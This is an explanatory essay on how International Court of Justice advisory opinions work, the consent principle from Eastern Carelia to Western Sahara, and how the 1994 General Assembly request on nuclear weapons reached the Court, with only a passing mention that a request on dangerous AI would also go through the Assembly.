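# International Court of Justice advisory opinions on weapons and security, and whether one could be sought on dangerous AI

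## How ICJ advisory opinions work and where consent comes in

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, settles legal disputes between states and gives advisory opinions, which are answers to legal questions from UN bodies. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto, has requested opinions on nuclear weapons, Israel's conduct in the Palestinian territories, Kosovo's declaration of independence, Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius, and climate change. A request about dangerous artificial intelligence would also go through the General Assembly. The Court can give an opinion without the consent of the states whose conduct is at issue, which is why supporters value the procedure and critics object to it.

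### Why a lawsuit between states needs consent

The Court has fifteen judges, no two from the same country. Under the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs its work, the General Assembly and the Security Council (the UN body responsible for peace and security) elect them in separate votes for nine-year terms. The Council's permanent members have no veto in that election.

A lawsuit between states is called a contentious case, and only states can be parties to one. The International Court of Justice cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative, and it can hear one only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The Court explains in its guide for the public that this rule, the consent principle, follows from the sovereignty of states, which are free to choose how they resolve their disputes. A state can consent in three ways. It can agree with its opponent to bring a particular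 dispute. It can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, and more than 300 treaties have one. Or it can make a standing declaration, with exceptions if it wishes, that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same.

Suppose a government brings a case against a neighbour whose weapons programme it believes breaks international law. If the neighbour has signed no treaty clause giving the court jurisdiction, and has either made no declaration accepting that jurisdiction or made one that excludes defence matters, the case fails before the judges consider whether the programme is lawful.

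A state that consents to the Court's jurisdiction risks a binding judgment against it. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, every member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. The judgment binds only the parties, and only for that case. If the losing side does not comply, the winner can turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures but does not have to.

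### From question to opinion

Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may request an advisory opinion on "any legal question". Other UN organs and specialised agencies need the Assembly's authorisation, and their questions must arise within the scope of their own activities. The Court declined the World Health Organization's request about nuclear weapons in 1996 because it fell outside that scope. According to the International Court of Justice's flyer *The Court at a glance* (2023), five UN organs and sixteen agencies can request opinions. States cannot, so a government that wants an opinion has to persuade one of these bodies to ask. For a general question about international security, that usually means winning a vote in the Assembly.

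The request takes the form of a resolution that contains the exact question. On 29 March 2023, for example, the Assembly asked what obligations states have to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences they face when they cause significant harm. It adopted that resolution by consensus. Karen Sokol's *A Glimpse into More Equitable International Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) counts it as only the Assembly's twentieth request for an advisory opinion.

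Articles 65 to 68 of the Statute govern what happens next. The Court recorded the date of each step in a labour law opinion, *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). The question came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers have seats. Its members had long disagreed about whether the convention, a 1948 treaty on freedom of association, protects strikes, which the text does not mention.

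| Step | Rule in the Statute | Date in the right-to-strike proceedings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution with the exact question | Article 65 | 10 November 2023 |
| Notice to all states entitled to appear | Article 66(1) | 14 November 2023 |
| Order on who may contribute | Article 66(2) | 16 November 2023 |
| Deadline for written statements | Article 66(2) | 16 May 2024 |
| Deadline for comments on others' statements | Article 66(4) | 16 September 2024 |
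| Public hearings | Article 66(2) | 6–8 October 2025 |
| Delivery in open court | Article 67 | 21 May 2026 |

The process took two and a half years, although the ILO had asked for an urgent answer. Thirty governments and organisations filed written statements on time. One was the United States, which had not joined the treaty but asked to take part as an ILO member. The United States and the United Kingdom later withdrew their statements, though British lawyers still spoke at the hearings.

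The International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023), a note on procedure, explains that the Court keeps submissions from non-governmental organisations outside the case file, though states may cite them as they would any other publication. In the ILO proceedings, the Court unusually invited six employers', workers' and cooperative organisations to contribute because of the ILO's make-up.

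In *Not Just a Participation Trophy* (2023), legal scholar Jane Hofbauer found that 125 states had addressed the Court in advisory proceedings by February 2023, compared with 104 in contentious cases, even though there had been only 27 advisory cases and 157 contentious ones. Hofbauer sees this broad participation as one reason why the advisory procedure suits questions that concern everyone. The climate proceedings then set a new record for participation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025).

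Before considering the substance of a request, the Court checks that it has jurisdiction. It interprets "any legal question" broadly. A question qualifies if it is framed in legal terms and can be answered by applying law, even if it is abstract or historical, requires the judges to establish facts, or was asked for political reasons. In its *Advisory Opinion on Western Sahara* (1975), for example, the Court accepted questions about the territory's status at the time of its colonisation.

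The Court then considers whether it should answer. Under Article 65 it "may" give an opinion, and the judges take this to mean that they can decline. But they hold that only "compelling reasons" justify a refusal, and the Court has never found any. Its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, refused once, in the Eastern Carelia case of 1923. In the strike proceedings, one participant argued that an opinion would decide a dispute between employers and workers without their consent and would damage the dialogue between them. The judges replied that years of talks had failed, that the ILO's constitution provides for sending such questions to the Court, and that they could not speculate about the effects of an opinion.

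The judges deliberate in private and vote on each operative paragraph, the numbered conclusions at the end of the opinion. Each needs a majority, and the President has a casting vote in a tie. The strike opinion has three such paragraphs. All fourteen judges who sat agreed that the Court had jurisdiction and that it should answer. On the substance, they voted ten to four that the treaty protects the right to strike. The four in the minority wrote dissenting opinions. Four judges in the majority wrote separate opinions, which typically support the result for different or additional reasons, and three more added declarations, which are usually shorter. Lawyers read these texts closely because they show how firm the majority was and on which points its position might later change.

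### Binding force and legal authority

No general rule obliges a state to comply with an advisory opinion. The duty in Article 94 covers decisions in cases to which a state is a party, and advisory proceedings have no parties. Taking part does not change this: in its answers to questions about the Kosovo proceedings, the International Court of Justice told states that participation would not make the opinion binding on them. The body that asked decides what to do with the answer. (A few treaties do make certain opinions binding, by prior agreement.)

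The law that the Court describes in an opinion may still bind states. The ILO treaty, for example, has 158 parties, according to PBS's *International Court of Justice says workers' right to strike is protected*. They had to respect it before the May 2026 opinion just as they do now, and the opinion added no new duty. But a government that argues that the treaty leaves strikes unprotected now has to explain why ten ICJ judges were wrong. Paul van der Heijden, a labour law expert whom PBS quoted, expects the opinion to help workers when their strikes end up in court. That help will be limited, because the judges declined to define the scope of the right or the conditions for using it.

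Other courts have given these opinions considerable weight. In 2021 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a separate court, held that legal findings in advisory opinions "carry no less weight and authority than those in judgments". It reasoned, in a passage Hofbauer quotes, that the ICJ reaches them with the same rigour. The ICJ is also unlikely to abandon its own reading of the law in a later case unless new facts or legal developments arise. But this authority depends on judges, ministry lawyers, negotiators and others choosing to rely on it. A government that rejects the Court's reasoning has not disobeyed a judgment, so nobody can take it to the Security Council under Article 94.

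An opinion's reach depends on the kind of law the Court finds. A treaty binds the states that joined it, while customary international law, or custom, is unwritten and binds all states. The Statute describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". It includes the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states and to shared areas. The Court applied that duty to greenhouse gas emissions in its climate opinion, which reached the Assembly as the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations* (2025). A country outside the climate treaties must therefore still show that its policies meet the customary standard.

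A practice becomes custom only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments nearly always receive a visiting president with a guard of honour, but this is not custom because they do it out of courtesy. They also refrain from putting a sitting foreign president on trial in their own courts, which is custom because they regard it as a legal duty. The distinction is much harder to draw with weapons, since a state may leave a weapon unused for decades out of prudence alone.

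Some duties are owed to the international community as a whole, or *erga omnes*, whereas a breach of a trade agreement between two states is normally a matter for those two alone. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that the Court classed the duty to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions as *erga omnes*. A landlocked country therefore has a legal interest in that duty being performed, as does an island that is losing its coast. That interest alone does not allow the landlocked country to bring a case, because, as Hofbauer points out, the ICJ requires consent in a contentious case however important the rule is. This is one reason why campaigners turn to advisory opinions.

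### Does an opinion get round consent?

Defenders of the advisory procedure say it leaves the consent principle untouched, because the Court is helping a UN body do its work, there is no defendant, and nobody receives an order. When American officials suggested that Vanuatu, the Pacific island state behind the climate request, had gone to court ahead of the climate negotiations, Sokol replied that only UN organs and specialised agencies, not individual states, can request an opinion, and that the General Assembly did so because its members had agreed that the question needed an answer. Some lawyers go further where duties *erga omnes* are involved. Pierre d'Argent, whom Hofbauer cites, argues that the common interest in such duties overrides any dispute between two states, so the consent objection should fail.

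Critics object that an advisory request can bring a dispute before the Court after a state has refused to have it judged. Spain argued this in the Western Sahara proceedings. Morocco had invited Spain to submit their dispute over the territory to the Court jointly, and Spain had declined. The General Assembly then asked for an opinion on questions that, according to the Court's summary, Spain considered substantially the same. On this view, the advisory route leads to "compulsory jurisdiction being achieved by a majority vote in a political organ", a phrase from the proceedings quoted in *Placing Sovereignty*, a paper on the later Chagos opinion. A state that accepts the Court's jurisdiction by declaration can exclude military matters, but it has no comparable way to exclude a question that other governments vote to ask.

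Defenders correctly reply that an opinion binds nobody, but this does not fully answer the complaint. They also tend to value opinions because courts and governments treat them as authoritative, so a state whose legal position the Court rejects has lost something even if no one can enforce the opinion. The critics' objection is weaker when the question is general. The Assembly's climate request singled out no state as a wrongdoer, and the Court discussed legal consequences in general terms, so it is hard to identify whose dispute it decided. The objection is strongest when the question is in substance a dispute between two identifiable states, one of which has refused to litigate it.

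The Court's own position lies between the two. In its Western Sahara opinion, the Court held that a state's lack of consent affects only whether answering a request would be proper, not whether the Court has the power to answer. The judges said they would decline if answering would circumvent the consent principle. A state that objects to a request therefore depends on the judges choosing not to answer, and so far they have answered every request within their jurisdiction.

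## The consent limit from Eastern Carelia to Western Sahara, 1923–1975

In July 1923, in Eastern Carelia, the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to give an advisory opinion because a state in the underlying dispute had not consented. That court gave opinions to the League of Nations much as the present Court gives them to the United Nations. No other request has been refused for lack of consent, and governments that dislike an advisory request have relied on the 1923 refusal ever since. Between 1950 and 1975 the present Court distinguished each new case from Eastern Carelia without overruling it, which eventually left an objecting state very little scope to block an opinion by withholding consent.

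### Finland's complaint against Soviet Russia

Eastern Carelia lies between Finland and the White Sea. Finland separated from Russia in 1917 and, while the two countries were at war, took two Carelian communes, Repola and Porajärvi, under its protection. In a peace treaty signed at Dorpat (now Tartu, in Estonia) on 14 October 1920, Finland agreed to return the communes, and Russia agreed to attach them to an autonomous territory of Eastern Carelia. The treaty barely defined this autonomy, but the Russian delegation added a declaration to the minutes of the signing that guaranteed the Carelians elected representatives, local taxes and the use of their own language in schools and government.

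The two governments soon disagreed about that declaration. Finland claimed to have given up the communes in return for it. Soviet Russia replied that it had only informed the Finns of an existing arrangement, and that Carelia was an internal affair.

Finland took the dispute to the League. In January 1922 the League's Council offered to examine it if both sides agreed, and Estonia, which had diplomatic relations with Moscow, passed on the invitation. Russia declined. Finland raised the dispute again, and in April 1923 the Council asked the Permanent Court whether the treaty articles and the declaration bound Russia towards Finland. Georgy Chicherin, the Soviet foreign minister, replied by telegram that the proceedings were "without legal value either in substance or in form". He added that Russia could not regard the League or its court as impartial because most League members did not recognise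 the Soviet government.

Seven of the eleven judges voted not to answer. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) gave several reasons, which later courts treated very differently:

- **Russia's refusal.** The judges applied the consent principle to mediation and arbitration as well as to lawsuits, and Russia had refused consent more than once.
- **Russia's absence from the League.** Members had accepted the League's procedures for settling disputes in advance, by joining. An outsider had to agree each time, so Russia's refusal counted for more than a member's would have.
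- **The missing facts.** Whether Russia had made a binding promise depended on what the delegates at Dorpat had agreed. The judges would have needed documents and perhaps witnesses from both sides, and they doubted that they could reach a judicial conclusion with only one side present.

The judges also rejected the argument that none of this mattered because they were only giving advice. The question concerned the main point of the dispute, so answering it would be "substantially equivalent to deciding the dispute between the parties". They wrote that a court cannot depart from the essential rules of its work, even in an advisory opinion.

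The judges expressly left open whether a pending dispute can ever be put to them for an opinion without the parties' consent, because they could decide the case without settling that question. Lawyers nevertheless came to cite the case for a general rule. *Searching for the Eastern Carelia Principle* (Burton 2019, European Society of International Law) says that, on the orthodox reading, an opinion on a dispute between two states requires consent, but that others doubted the opinion's weight as a precedent almost at once. *The Settlement of Inter-State Disputes through ICJ Advisory Opinions* (Priess 2026) traces the doctrine to an *obiter dictum*, a remark that a court makes without needing it for its result. In 1925 the Permanent Court answered a request about the frontier between Turkey and Iraq, although Turkey was then outside the League and stayed away from the hearings.

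### Advice to the Assembly, not to the states

The present Court first faced the Eastern Carelia precedent at the start of the Cold War. In their peace treaties after the Second World War, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had promised to respect human rights, and the United States, the United Kingdom and others accused them of breaking that promise. Under the treaties, such disputes were to go first to direct talks, then for two months to the American, British and Soviet heads of mission in the capital concerned, and then to a commission with one member from each side and a third from a neutral country. The three accused governments denied the charges and refused to appoint anyone to the commissions.

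In October 1949 the General Assembly asked the Court whether these were disputes under the treaties and, if so, whether the three governments had to appoint their members. All three objected that they had not consented and that no court could take up a legal question pending between states without consent.

The judges replied that this confused lawsuits with advisory proceedings. In the International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania* (1950), they held that an advisory opinion is not binding and goes "not to the States, but to the organ which is entitled to request it". No state, UN member or not, can therefore prevent an opinion that the UN wants in order to decide what to do. Because the Court is itself part of the UN, it should in principle not refuse a request.

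This reasoning alone would have left the 1923 precedent with no force, since every advisory opinion is non-binding and goes to the body that asked for it. But because the judges were free to decline, they also explained why this case was "profoundly different" from Eastern Carelia. The Assembly had asked only whether the treaty procedure applied, not whether Bulgaria was jailing its opponents unlawfully. The commissions would still decide that, along with any objection to their own powers, so the Court's answer could not compromise either side's legal position. The Court answered yes to both questions by eleven votes to three. The dissenters, Judges Winiarski, Zoričić and Krylov, thought it should have declined.

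The three governments still appointed nobody. The Assembly had foreseen this and had also asked whether the UN Secretary-General could then appoint the third member, so that a commission could sit with two. In a second opinion that July, the judges said no, because the treaties let the Secretary-General step in only when both sides had named their own members and could not agree on the third. The commissions never met. Although the Court had rejected the objection to its own role, the three governments were able to block a procedure they had agreed to by refusing to appoint members.

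### Who pays for peacekeeping

The first big confrontation over an opinion on security was about paying for UN troops. The UN had sent forces to the Middle East after the Suez crisis of 1956 and to the Congo in 1960, and the Assembly had divided the cost among the members. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, arguing that only the Security Council, where it had a veto, could take such action. France refused to pay for the Congo force. On 20 December 1961 the Assembly asked the Court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 of the Charter requires members to bear in shares set by the Assembly.

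France had proposed an amendment that would also have asked whether the spending was decided in conformity with the Charter, but the Assembly rejected it. The judges concluded that they could still examine the point if they needed to. According to its summary of the case, the International Court of Justice found no "compelling reason" to refuse an answer. There was no dispute between two states that an answer might settle, and the question concerned the budget of the body that had asked it.

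In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the International Court of Justice advised on 20 July 1962, by nine votes to five, that the costs of the UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo were expenses of the Organization. The majority held that the Security Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace and security, that only coercive action is reserved to the Council, and that neither force was an enforcement operation against a state. That reading also supports the General Assembly's competence to discuss security matters and make recommendations about them, which it needs if it is to ask the Court about weapons.

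The Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962, but the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay. Unusually, the Charter attached a penalty to the duty the Court had described. Under Article 19, a member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed that mark, and France was about to. The United States demanded that the Assembly apply the rule. Most members feared that the Soviet Union would walk out if it did, so the Assembly held almost no votes in its 1964–65 session and avoided deciding whether the Soviet Union could vote. In August 1965 the United States announced that it would no longer insist on applying Article 19 to these arrears, and that it reserved the right to withhold its own payments if it had strong reasons.

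The Americans had a favourable opinion, the Assembly's endorsement of it and a sanction written into the Charter, but they still could not make a major power pay. The opinion did prevent the Soviet view of the Charter from becoming the accepted one, and it gave the UN a legal basis for charging members for peacekeeping.

### Two members object

The Soviet Union was not a member of the League in 1923. South Africa and Spain were members of the UN when they objected in the 1970s, and their membership weakened their objections.

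After the First World War, South Africa received South West Africa, now Namibia, as a mandate, a territory it was to govern on behalf of the League of Nations for the benefit of the inhabitants. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. The International Court of Justice recounts that the Security Council declared South Africa's presence illegal in January 1970 and in July asked the Court what legal consequences followed for states.

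South Africa invoked Eastern Carelia. It argued that the judges could not answer the question without deciding legal and factual issues on which South Africa and other states disagreed, though it did not claim that the question itself was a dispute. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). It observed that states had held different views on the law in practically every advisory proceeding, and that if everyone agreed there would be no need to ask. The Security Council wanted advice on the consequences of its own decisions. South Africa, unlike Soviet Russia, belonged to the organisation that had asked, was bound by the Charter article on advisory requests, and had come to court to argue its case in full.

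The Court also had enough evidence to give an opinion. Russia had withheld its evidence in Eastern Carelia, but South Africa offered to supply more and proposed a plebiscite in the territory, supervised jointly by its government and the Court. After the hearings, the judges decided that they needed neither the further evidence nor the plebiscite. According to the International Court of Justice, they held by thirteen votes to two that South Africa was in Namibia illegally and had to withdraw at once. South Africa rejected the opinion and kept control of the territory until Namibia became independent in 1990.

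Spain had a better case. It governed Western Sahara as a colony and was planning a referendum there, while Morocco and Mauritania both claimed the territory. In September 1974 King Hassan II of Morocco proposed that Morocco and Spain bring a joint case on whether the land had belonged to nobody when Spain arrived, but Spain did not reply. In December the Assembly asked the Court whether the territory had belonged to nobody at the time of colonisation and, if not, what legal ties it then had with Morocco and with "the Mauritanian entity". It also urged Spain to postpone the referendum.

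The judges agreed with Spain on two preliminary points. In May 1975 they found that there appeared to be a legal dispute between Spain and Morocco and that the questions could be connected with it, so they allowed Morocco to choose an additional judge for the case. The Court had refused South Africa one in 1971 because it saw no pending dispute. The judges also accepted that Spain had never consented. Spain had abstained in the Assembly's vote and argued before the Court, but neither act cancelled the objections it had made throughout.

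Because consent affects the propriety of giving an advisory opinion and not the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, the remaining question was whether an answer would circumvent the consent principle. In *Western Sahara* (1975), the Court cited such circumvention as one example of when answering would be improper, and wrote that its discretion under the Statute gave it sufficient means to prevent this.

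They found no circumvention in Spain's case, for several reasons:

- Spain had accepted the Charter and the Statute, and so had consented in general to the Court's advisory role.
- The controversy had grown up inside the UN. In 1958 Spain told the Secretary-General that its African territories were Spanish provinces, Morocco lodged its reservations there, and the two kept arguing in the Assembly. Morocco's letter of 1974 did not take the matter out of that setting.
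- The Assembly's questions were broader than Morocco's proposal. They brought in Mauritania, whose claims overlapped with Morocco's, and they formed part of the Assembly's work on decolonisation.
- The Assembly wanted the answer for its own use, to decide how the territory should be decolonised. It was not asking the judges to settle a quarrel for it.
- The answer would leave Spain's present position alone. The questions concerned Morocco's rights at the time of colonisation, and nobody had asked whether Spain lawfully administered the territory in 1975.

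Spain also argued that the Court could not establish the facts, since nobody in advisory proceedings has to produce evidence. The judges found the material before them sufficient. Spain alone had submitted six volumes of information and documents and two more of further documents, Morocco and Mauritania had filed their own, and five states had spoken over 27 public sittings. The judges read the 1923 opinion to mean that Russia's absence had mattered because it left the earlier court without enough material, and that a state's absence was not in itself a reason to decline to give an opinion.

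These reasons differ in strength. Nearly every state is a UN member, so if membership were enough by itself, almost no state could rely on the consent limit. The UN origin of the controversy is also a weak reason, because a state with a grievance can help make it a UN matter by raising it in the Assembly for years. Morocco's claim to the territory was still essentially a claim against Spain, even though Morocco made it at the UN. The last reason is the most convincing but also the narrowest. Spain lost little from an answer about the nineteenth century, but a state could lose a great deal from an answer about its current conduct or borders.

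On the substance, the Court found some historical ties between Western Sahara and the two claimants, but none of territorial sovereignty and none that affected the people's right to decide their own future. Judge Ignacio-Pinto (1975), in *Western Sahara*, accepted part of the opinion only because of that conclusion. Within hours, King Hassan announced a march of 350,000 Moroccans into the territory. In November Spain agreed to hand over the administration to Morocco and Mauritania, and the referendum did not take place. Spain had feared that the opinion would damage its legal position, but it left because of pressure from Morocco, whose claim to sovereignty the Court had rejected.

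### What an objecting state had to prove by 1975

Priess reduces the doctrine to three elements: a dispute between two states, a lack of consent, and the use of an advisory opinion to settle that dispute. The Court did not say in 1975 which of its reasons would have been enough alone. Israel and the United Kingdom, which later objected to requests about the Palestinian territories and the Chagos Islands, therefore had to argue over a longer list of questions:

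1. Is there a legal dispute with another particular state, and does it exist independently of the UN's own work on the subject? South Africa failed on the dispute itself, and Spain on its independence from the UN.
2. Has the state refused to let a court settle that dispute, and has it kept up its objection? Spain won this point, and taking part in the proceedings did not cost it the win.
3. Would an answer decide the main point of the dispute and so affect the state's rights today? An answer limited to procedure, as in 1950, or to history, as in 1975, would not.
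4. Does the UN body want the dispute settled, or does it want guidance for its own decisions? The Court looks for this purpose in the resolution that contains the request, and the states that want an opinion write that resolution.
5. Separately from consent, are the facts before the Court too thin for a judicial answer, even after other states and the UN Secretariat have filed what they have?

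## How the nuclear weapons question reached the Court, 1992–1996

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The request did not single out a state or concern a pending dispute, so its opponents could not use the consent argument that South Africa and Spain had tried in the 1970s. They argued instead that the question was too abstract and too political for a court, that the judges would have to make law to answer it, and that any answer would harm disarmament talks. On 8 July 1996 the Court voted thirteen to one to answer the question, and on the same day it refused to answer a similar one from the World Health Organization (WHO).

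### The World Court Project

The plan began with Harold Evans, a retired judge in New Zealand. In March 1987 he urged the governments of New Zealand and Australia, in open letters to their leaders, to seek an advisory opinion, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026), a history by one of the campaign's founding organisations. In 1992 three international groups launched the World Court Project to pursue the idea: International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms and the International Peace Bureau. More than 500 organisations eventually joined the project.

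By 1993 states had negotiated treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, but not nuclear ones. The campaigners wanted the Court to confirm that the general rules of war already made nuclear weapons illegal. They relied partly on the Martens clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 under which the "laws of humanity" and the public conscience protect people where no specific rule does. They collected signed declarations against nuclear weapons to show the judges what the public conscience was.

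Since only UN bodies can request an opinion, the doctors lobbied the WHO and the lawyers lobbied the General Assembly. PNND, a network of parliamentarians working for nuclear disarmament, credits the New Zealand doctor Erich Geiringer with the WHO plan. The WHO plan succeeded first. On 14 May 1993 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, decided to ask the Court whether, given the effects on health and the environment, using nuclear weapons in war would breach a state's obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution.

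*The World Court Project*, a doctoral thesis by Dewes, one of the campaign's leaders, calls the campaign an unprecedented citizens' initiative. Judge Shigeru Oda, who cast the only vote against answering the Assembly, criticised the request's origins in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda* (1996), arguing that a handful of private organisations had failed to win a ban through diplomacy and then tried to get one from the judges. But many governments had also long wanted a ban. The Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons unlawful in 1961, and every year since 1982 it had called for a convention against their use, but no negotiations followed.

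### Two attempts in the General Assembly

On 9 November 1993 Indonesia introduced a draft request on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances. The draft went to the First Committee, where the Assembly's members first vote on disarmament and security resolutions. The sponsors dropped it ten days later, and Oda notes that they gave no reason. Campaigners have blamed pressure from the United States, Britain and France on non-aligned governments. There were also doubts within the movement. Malta later told the committee that it had wanted the draft withdrawn because it feared the request would harm other disarmament talks.

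Non-aligned ministers meeting in Cairo in mid-1994 decided to reintroduce the draft and this time put it to a vote. Indonesia reintroduced it in November. Morocco then moved that the First Committee take no action, arguing that the movement's consensus had "seriously eroded". The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 24th Meeting* (1994), a verbatim record, contains the debate and both committee votes. The final vote is in the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice* (1994).

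| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morocco's motion to take no action, First Committee, 18 November 1994 | 45 | 67 | 15 |
| Draft request, First Committee, 18 November 1994 | 77 | 33 | 21 |
| Resolution 49/75 K, full Assembly, 15 December 1994 | 78 | 43 | 38 |

"Is the threat or use of nuclear weapons", the Assembly asked, "in any circumstance permitted under international law?" It wanted the answer urgently.

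Seventy-eight of the UN's 185 members, or 42 percent, voted for the request. The sponsors gained one vote between the committee and the full Assembly, while their opponents gained ten. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, as did every member of the European Union except Ireland. China did not vote. New Zealand and San Marino were the only Western countries in favour. The Non-Aligned Movement split. Benin, Senegal and Malta voted against a text submitted in their name, and Chile, which had voted for it in committee out of loyalty to the movement's majority, abstained in the Assembly. Vanuatu, which later led the campaign for the climate opinion, also abstained.

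Some states that abstained agreed with the sponsors about the law. Sweden thought using nuclear weapons was illegal, but worried that a second request would delay the Court's answer to the WHO.

### Why the WHO was the wrong body to ask

A UN specialised agency may request an advisory opinion only on questions within the scope of its activities, and the judges held, by eleven votes to three, that the WHO's question fell outside that scope. The WHO's constitution allowed it to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but it had asked whether using them was lawful. Doctors would have to treat the victims, and health ministries prepare for them, in the same way whether or not an attack was legal. The judges added that questions about the use of force and armaments belonged to the UN itself.

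The WHO's lawyer had argued that the agency had long worked on preventing nuclear war as a health issue. The argument has some merit, because no health service could cope with a nuclear war, and a legal ruling might help to prevent one. But the majority treated the legality of the weapons as separate from their effects.

The Assembly, by contrast, was entitled to ask its question. Some opponents claimed that it, too, could ask only about its own work. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice found no need to decide this, since the UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and expressly mentions disarmament and the development of international law. The Assembly could ask even though it can only make recommendations on these subjects and states were conducting the main disarmament talks elsewhere.

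In June 1994 the *Written Statement of the Government of the United States of America* (1994) argued that the WHO was not competent to ask the Court its question. Five months later Britain, Germany and Canada urged the General Assembly not to make its own request, partly because the Court already had the WHO's. That advice looks odd in hindsight, because the Court went on to refuse the WHO's request and would have had no other if the Assembly had followed it.

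A specialised agency can therefore request an opinion only on a legal question that matters for its own functions, even if it has expertise in the subject. A campaign that wins only in such an agency risks having the Court refuse the request on this ground, a risk it would avoid in the General Assembly.

### The hearings in The Hague

Twenty-eight states filed written statements on the Assembly's request. Twenty-two spoke at the hearings on both requests, held from 30 October to 15 November 1995. Three others, Colombia, Guyana and Nauru, had planned to speak but withdrew at the last minute. Peace and Health Blog says they were among the campaign's strongest supporters and gave in to pressure. Nauru also withdrew written comments it had filed.

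Thirteen of the speakers argued that nuclear weapons were illegal. The Marshall Islands brought Lijon Eknilang, a survivor of American nuclear testing, who described her miscarriages and the deformed babies born on her atoll. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who spoke in Japan's delegation, defied their government's instructions by calling the weapons illegal, and the government distanced itself from their remarks. Australia's foreign minister argued that even possessing nuclear weapons was illegal, but Australia also asked the Court not to answer the question, because it feared that the judges might find the weapons lawful.

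### An abstract question

The fullest version of this objection is in the *Written Statement of the Government of the United States of America* (1995). The United States accepted that the Assembly had the power to ask, but objected that the judges had no definite situation to which they could apply the law. It argued that whether a nuclear strike is lawful depends on the weapon and its effects, the military need to destroy the target and the danger to civilians, and that nobody can know these in advance. Any answer, it said, would be speculation and would give the Assembly no practical guidance.

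Oda agreed. He found only one earlier request that had raised a general legal question, the 1951 request about reservations to the Genocide Convention. It arose from the practical problem of whether a state counted as a party to the treaty if others objected to its reservations.

The International Court of Justice replied that only contentious cases need a specific dispute, and that it may advise on any legal question, "abstract or otherwise". It said it could apply the relevant rules without writing "scenarios" or studying different types of nuclear weapon. On practical guidance, it said the Assembly could decide for itself whether it needed an opinion.

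This answers the objection that there was no dispute. The American objection about facts was stronger, and the Court never fully addressed it. The judges could not say whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, and they gave the limited facts available to them as one reason.

In its reply about practical guidance, the Court in effect declined to examine the question. Oda complained that hardly any supporter had explained why the law needed clarifying in 1994. That is a little unfair, since Malaysia had told the First Committee that an opinion could provide the "legal and moral parameters" for disarmament. But under the Court's approach, the sponsors did not have to give a reason.

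### A political question

France and Russia put this objection most sharply in the First Committee. France said that even asking whether one category of weapon was legal challenged every state's right to choose its means of defence. It called the matter "a purely political issue" and warned that using the Court for partisan ends would put the Court's credibility at risk. Russia argued that nuclear weapons differ from other arms because they have a political function: states keep them to deter war, not to fight it. It added that states had accepted the existence of nuclear weapons in the many treaties that regulate them.

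At the hearings, Germany said that nuclear deterrence had preserved peace and freedom and that only politics could answer the question. Britain thought that a second request would look like an attempt to pressure the judges while they were considering the WHO's request. Oda went further and called the request a "caricature of the advisory procedure". In his view, the sponsors could not have expected the judges to reply that nuclear weapons were always permitted, so they wanted approval for a conclusion they had already reached. The resolution's preamble gives this view some support, because it lists seven earlier resolutions in which the Assembly had called the use of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity.

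The International Court of Justice held that a question can be legal even if it has political aspects, as many questions in international life do. It considered comparing what states might do with what the law requires of them to be ordinary judicial work. It quoted its 1980 remark that an organisation may particularly need legal advice when political considerations are prominent. It also declined to consider the request's political history or how the votes had divided. A request adopted by a narrow vote therefore has the same standing before the Court as a unanimous one.

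The Court was right that the question was a legal one. Even those who opposed its answering the question treated it, in effect, as legal. In case the Court did decide to answer, the United States explained at length why no treaty or custom generally banned nuclear weapons, and which rules would govern a particular attack.

France and the United States also worried that the Court would lose authority by ruling on what the nuclear powers regarded as a matter of national survival. The judges said that political implications had no bearing on their jurisdiction, and said no more about the concern. Oda thought afterwards that the incomplete answer had hurt the Court's credibility.

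### Judges as lawmakers

Several states argued that no existing rule applied, so the judges would have to invent one to answer the question. The Court replied that this assumed the law contained no relevant rules, which it had yet to examine. It said that it "states the existing law and does not legislate", although it has to specify a rule's scope and sometimes notes where the law is heading.

That last qualification concedes a good deal. Musto and Tzanakopoulos (2025) observe in *The ICJ and "progressive causes"* that the line between describing a general trend and creating new law is often fine, and that a court's rulings change the law as they accumulate. But the objection was weak in this case. Even the United States agreed that humanitarian law, the body of rules on how wars may be fought, applied to any use of nuclear weapons, so the judges had plenty of existing law to work with.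 When they found the law unclear on the case of a state fighting for its survival, they did not make up a rule. They had warned that they might not be able to answer completely, which they considered different from refusing to answer.

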